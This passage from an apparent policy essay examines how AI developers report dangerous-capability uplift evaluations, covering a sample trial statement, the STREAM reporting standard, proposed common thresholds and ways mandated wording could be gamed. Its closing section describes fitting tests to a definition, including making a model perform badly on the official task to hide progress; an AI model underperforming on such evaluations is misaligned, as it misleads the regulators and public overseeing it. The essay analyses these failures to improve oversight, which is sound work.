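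> On 1 September 2026 we lodged a sealed description of a stand-in planning task with the national AI institute, including its marking rules and the failures we expected, and fixed our margin at a rise of 10 percentage points in the success rate. In October we gave the task to 400 people with biology degrees. Half used Model X, with its safeguards removed and web search switched on. The other half used a search engine without AI answers. Everyone had two days. Graders who did not know who had used the model passed 41 of the 200 attempts made with it and 40 of the 200 made without it. The upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval is a rise of about 8 points, so any uplift on this task was smaller than our margin. A separate trial included only 12 experienced virologists, too few for us to tell whether the model helps people like them. We will withdraw this statement if a later trial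 of Model X on this task finds a rise of 10 points or more. The institute adds: "The company ran the task it had lodged, and we obtained the same figures from its records. It has lodged two definitions this year and reported on both. We would have chosen a margin of 5 points, and these results do not exclude a rise of that size."

An attacker learns from this only that the task involved planning. The institute's last sentence is uncomfortable for the developer, but an official who would worry about a 5-point rise needs to read it.

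### What the existing proposals would add

*STREAM (ChemBio)* is the most developed proposal for better reporting. It has 28 criteria, and its drafters consulted 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. A reviewer gives each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. Information counts only if it is in the model report itself, much as in the European rule on green claims. *STREAM* also includes a three-page template for developers, with a sentence about what would have justified a higher risk level.

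The standard scores only how a test is reported, so a developer could get full marks for candidly describing a bad test. Its first version covers sets of questions and similar tests of a model's abilities, and gives only preliminary guidance on trials with people. A developer could follow it completely and still write "no meaningful uplift" without stating a margin.

The review by Reed and colleagues suggests that developers could improve quickly by copying one another. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met in full or in part by at least one of the three reports, but no single test came close to that. OpenAI's best-documented test met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. On the Virology Capabilities Test, DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. When the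 reviewers added human scores to DeepMind's six tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three and was plausibly level with them on the rest.

All three reviewers had helped to write the standard, and the developers had published their reports before it existed. The reviewers did send their judgements to the companies for comment before finishing. Their findings describe the spring of 2025, and at least Anthropic has since published more of its thresholds.

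The Frontier Model Forum suggested a consensus on how large an effect counts as "significant", but proposed no figure or timetable. To reach a verdict, companies would also have to agree on how to combine the evidence, because the Forum recommends using several kinds and says it is unclear which combination shows that a model has crossed a threshold.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor, a threshold at which every company would have to act, though any company could choose a stricter one. They give an example from cybersecurity. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI's framework had a threshold for this kind of ability, and OpenAI added safeguards. Anthropic's framework had no such threshold, although its model succeeded more often. If the floor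 had been set at any completed attack within a fixed computing budget, both companies would have had to act.

For biology, they offer only a "target specification" for a floor that nobody can apply yet. Experts would estimate, as a range, how much AI raises the chance of success at each stage of an attack. Thousands of computer simulations would then combine these estimates. The floor would be crossed if more than a tenth of the simulations gave an overall increase above a registered ratio, such as a doubling. The increase would also have to come mainly from the stages where physical work and hands-on skill now hold people back.

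This rule is cautious under uncertainty because a minority of bad simulations is enough to trigger it. But experts have not yet produced estimates for those stages in a form that companies share. The researchers also set their threshold for very large-scale harm, so a model could stay below it and still contribute to an attack that causes far more than the 50 deaths or serious injuries specified in California's SB 53. For now, the proposal is more useful as a list of what to measure than as a source of wording.

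### How compulsory wording could fail

If a law required every developer to define "meaningful" and report against its definition, developers could comply by choosing margins so large that no model would exceed them. A regulator might suspect this if every model passed for years while scores on other tests kept rising, or if a company's margin was far above the one its own specialists would choose.

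Well-meant common standards can drift the same way. For AI that automates AI research, Anterola and colleagues looked for a minimum compatible with three companies' thresholds. They chose a fivefold acceleration of AI progress for three months, based on the company threshold that takes the most advanced abilities to trigger. Every company can accept such a minimum because none would have to be stricter.

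Supporters of a mandate can answer that a lenient margin is at least public. A journalist can ask a company why it would tolerate a rise of 50 points, but would learn little by asking what it means by "meaningful". Public scrutiny can expose an absurd margin, but one of 15 points might look reasonable to most readers and still be too high, so a public body would have to set a maximum for each kind of task.

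Boilerplate is harder to prevent. Lawyers would soon agree on a safe paragraph, and each new system card would repeat it with a different model name. Anyone could detect this by comparing consecutive cards. If the model has changed but the actor, the test date and the list of weaknesses haven't, the developer has probably copied them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* tries to avoid the problem by asking narrow questions, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, instead of asking developers to "describe" how they built a test.

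It also helps if every developer uses the same sentence, because readers can then easily spot a change in the wording or a figure that has doubled. The wording can stay the same as long as the numbers come from new tests. ISED likewise favours templates for evaluation reports but warns that overly rigid formats could encourage gaming.

A requirement for numbers could also produce false precision. A company might test a handful of people and report that its model makes people "1.97 times" as good at a task. The signs of false precision are a decimal point without a confidence interval, or an interval too narrow for the number of participants. Even a simple test score is uncertain. In an example from ISED, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95 percent interval of 74 to 89 percent, so a rival model that answers 87 correctly may be no better.

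Going back to adjectives would only hide the uncertainty. Developers should instead be required to give the interval with the number, and allowed to write "we cannot tell" without a penalty. They should also state that the number applies only to what they tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating a single study as evidence about one combination of people, task and model, not about AI in general.

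Some companies would rather publish nothing. When Reed and colleagues chose reports to review, they found that some developers had released no report for their flagship model, or had written too little about chemical and biological tests to be worth comparing. To cover these developers, a mandate would have to require a statement and accept "we have not measured uplift" as a lawful answer. Writing that sentence costs nothing, so a small developer could not claim that the rule was too expensive. Customers would also learn that the developer had not measured uplift, which they can't tell when it publishes nothing.

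Sealing too much would have a similar effect. A developer could deposit the actor, the baseline and the margin with a verifier along with the task, and publish only that the verifier was satisfied. Readers would notice the missing parts at once. The rule could prevent this by listing the parts that a developer may seal only if it gives a specific reason.

A test fitted to the definition is the hardest failure to detect. Once a developer knows which task counts, it can train the model to do badly on that task alone, or choose a version of the test that hides progress. The second can happen by accident. OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test in a format where the model picks one answer, so a reader would have concluded that the model had not improved. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, where the model has to find every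 correct answer. Reed and colleagues note that o3 scored 44 percent in that format and o1 scored 35 percent.

A verifier could look for fitting by running a related task that the developer has never seen. If the model helps people much more on the new task than on the official one, something is wrong with the official one. Vaccaro and colleagues would also require evidence that results on a stand-in task predict results on similar tasks. They suggest that, at a minimum, the stand-in should account for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on those tasks. This threshold is low, since it could leave nearly three quarters of the variation unexplained, but developers have rarely published any such check. Changing the task every year would make fitting harder but would prevent comparisons between models. A verifier could deal with both problems by keeping half of the tasks and replacing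 the rest.
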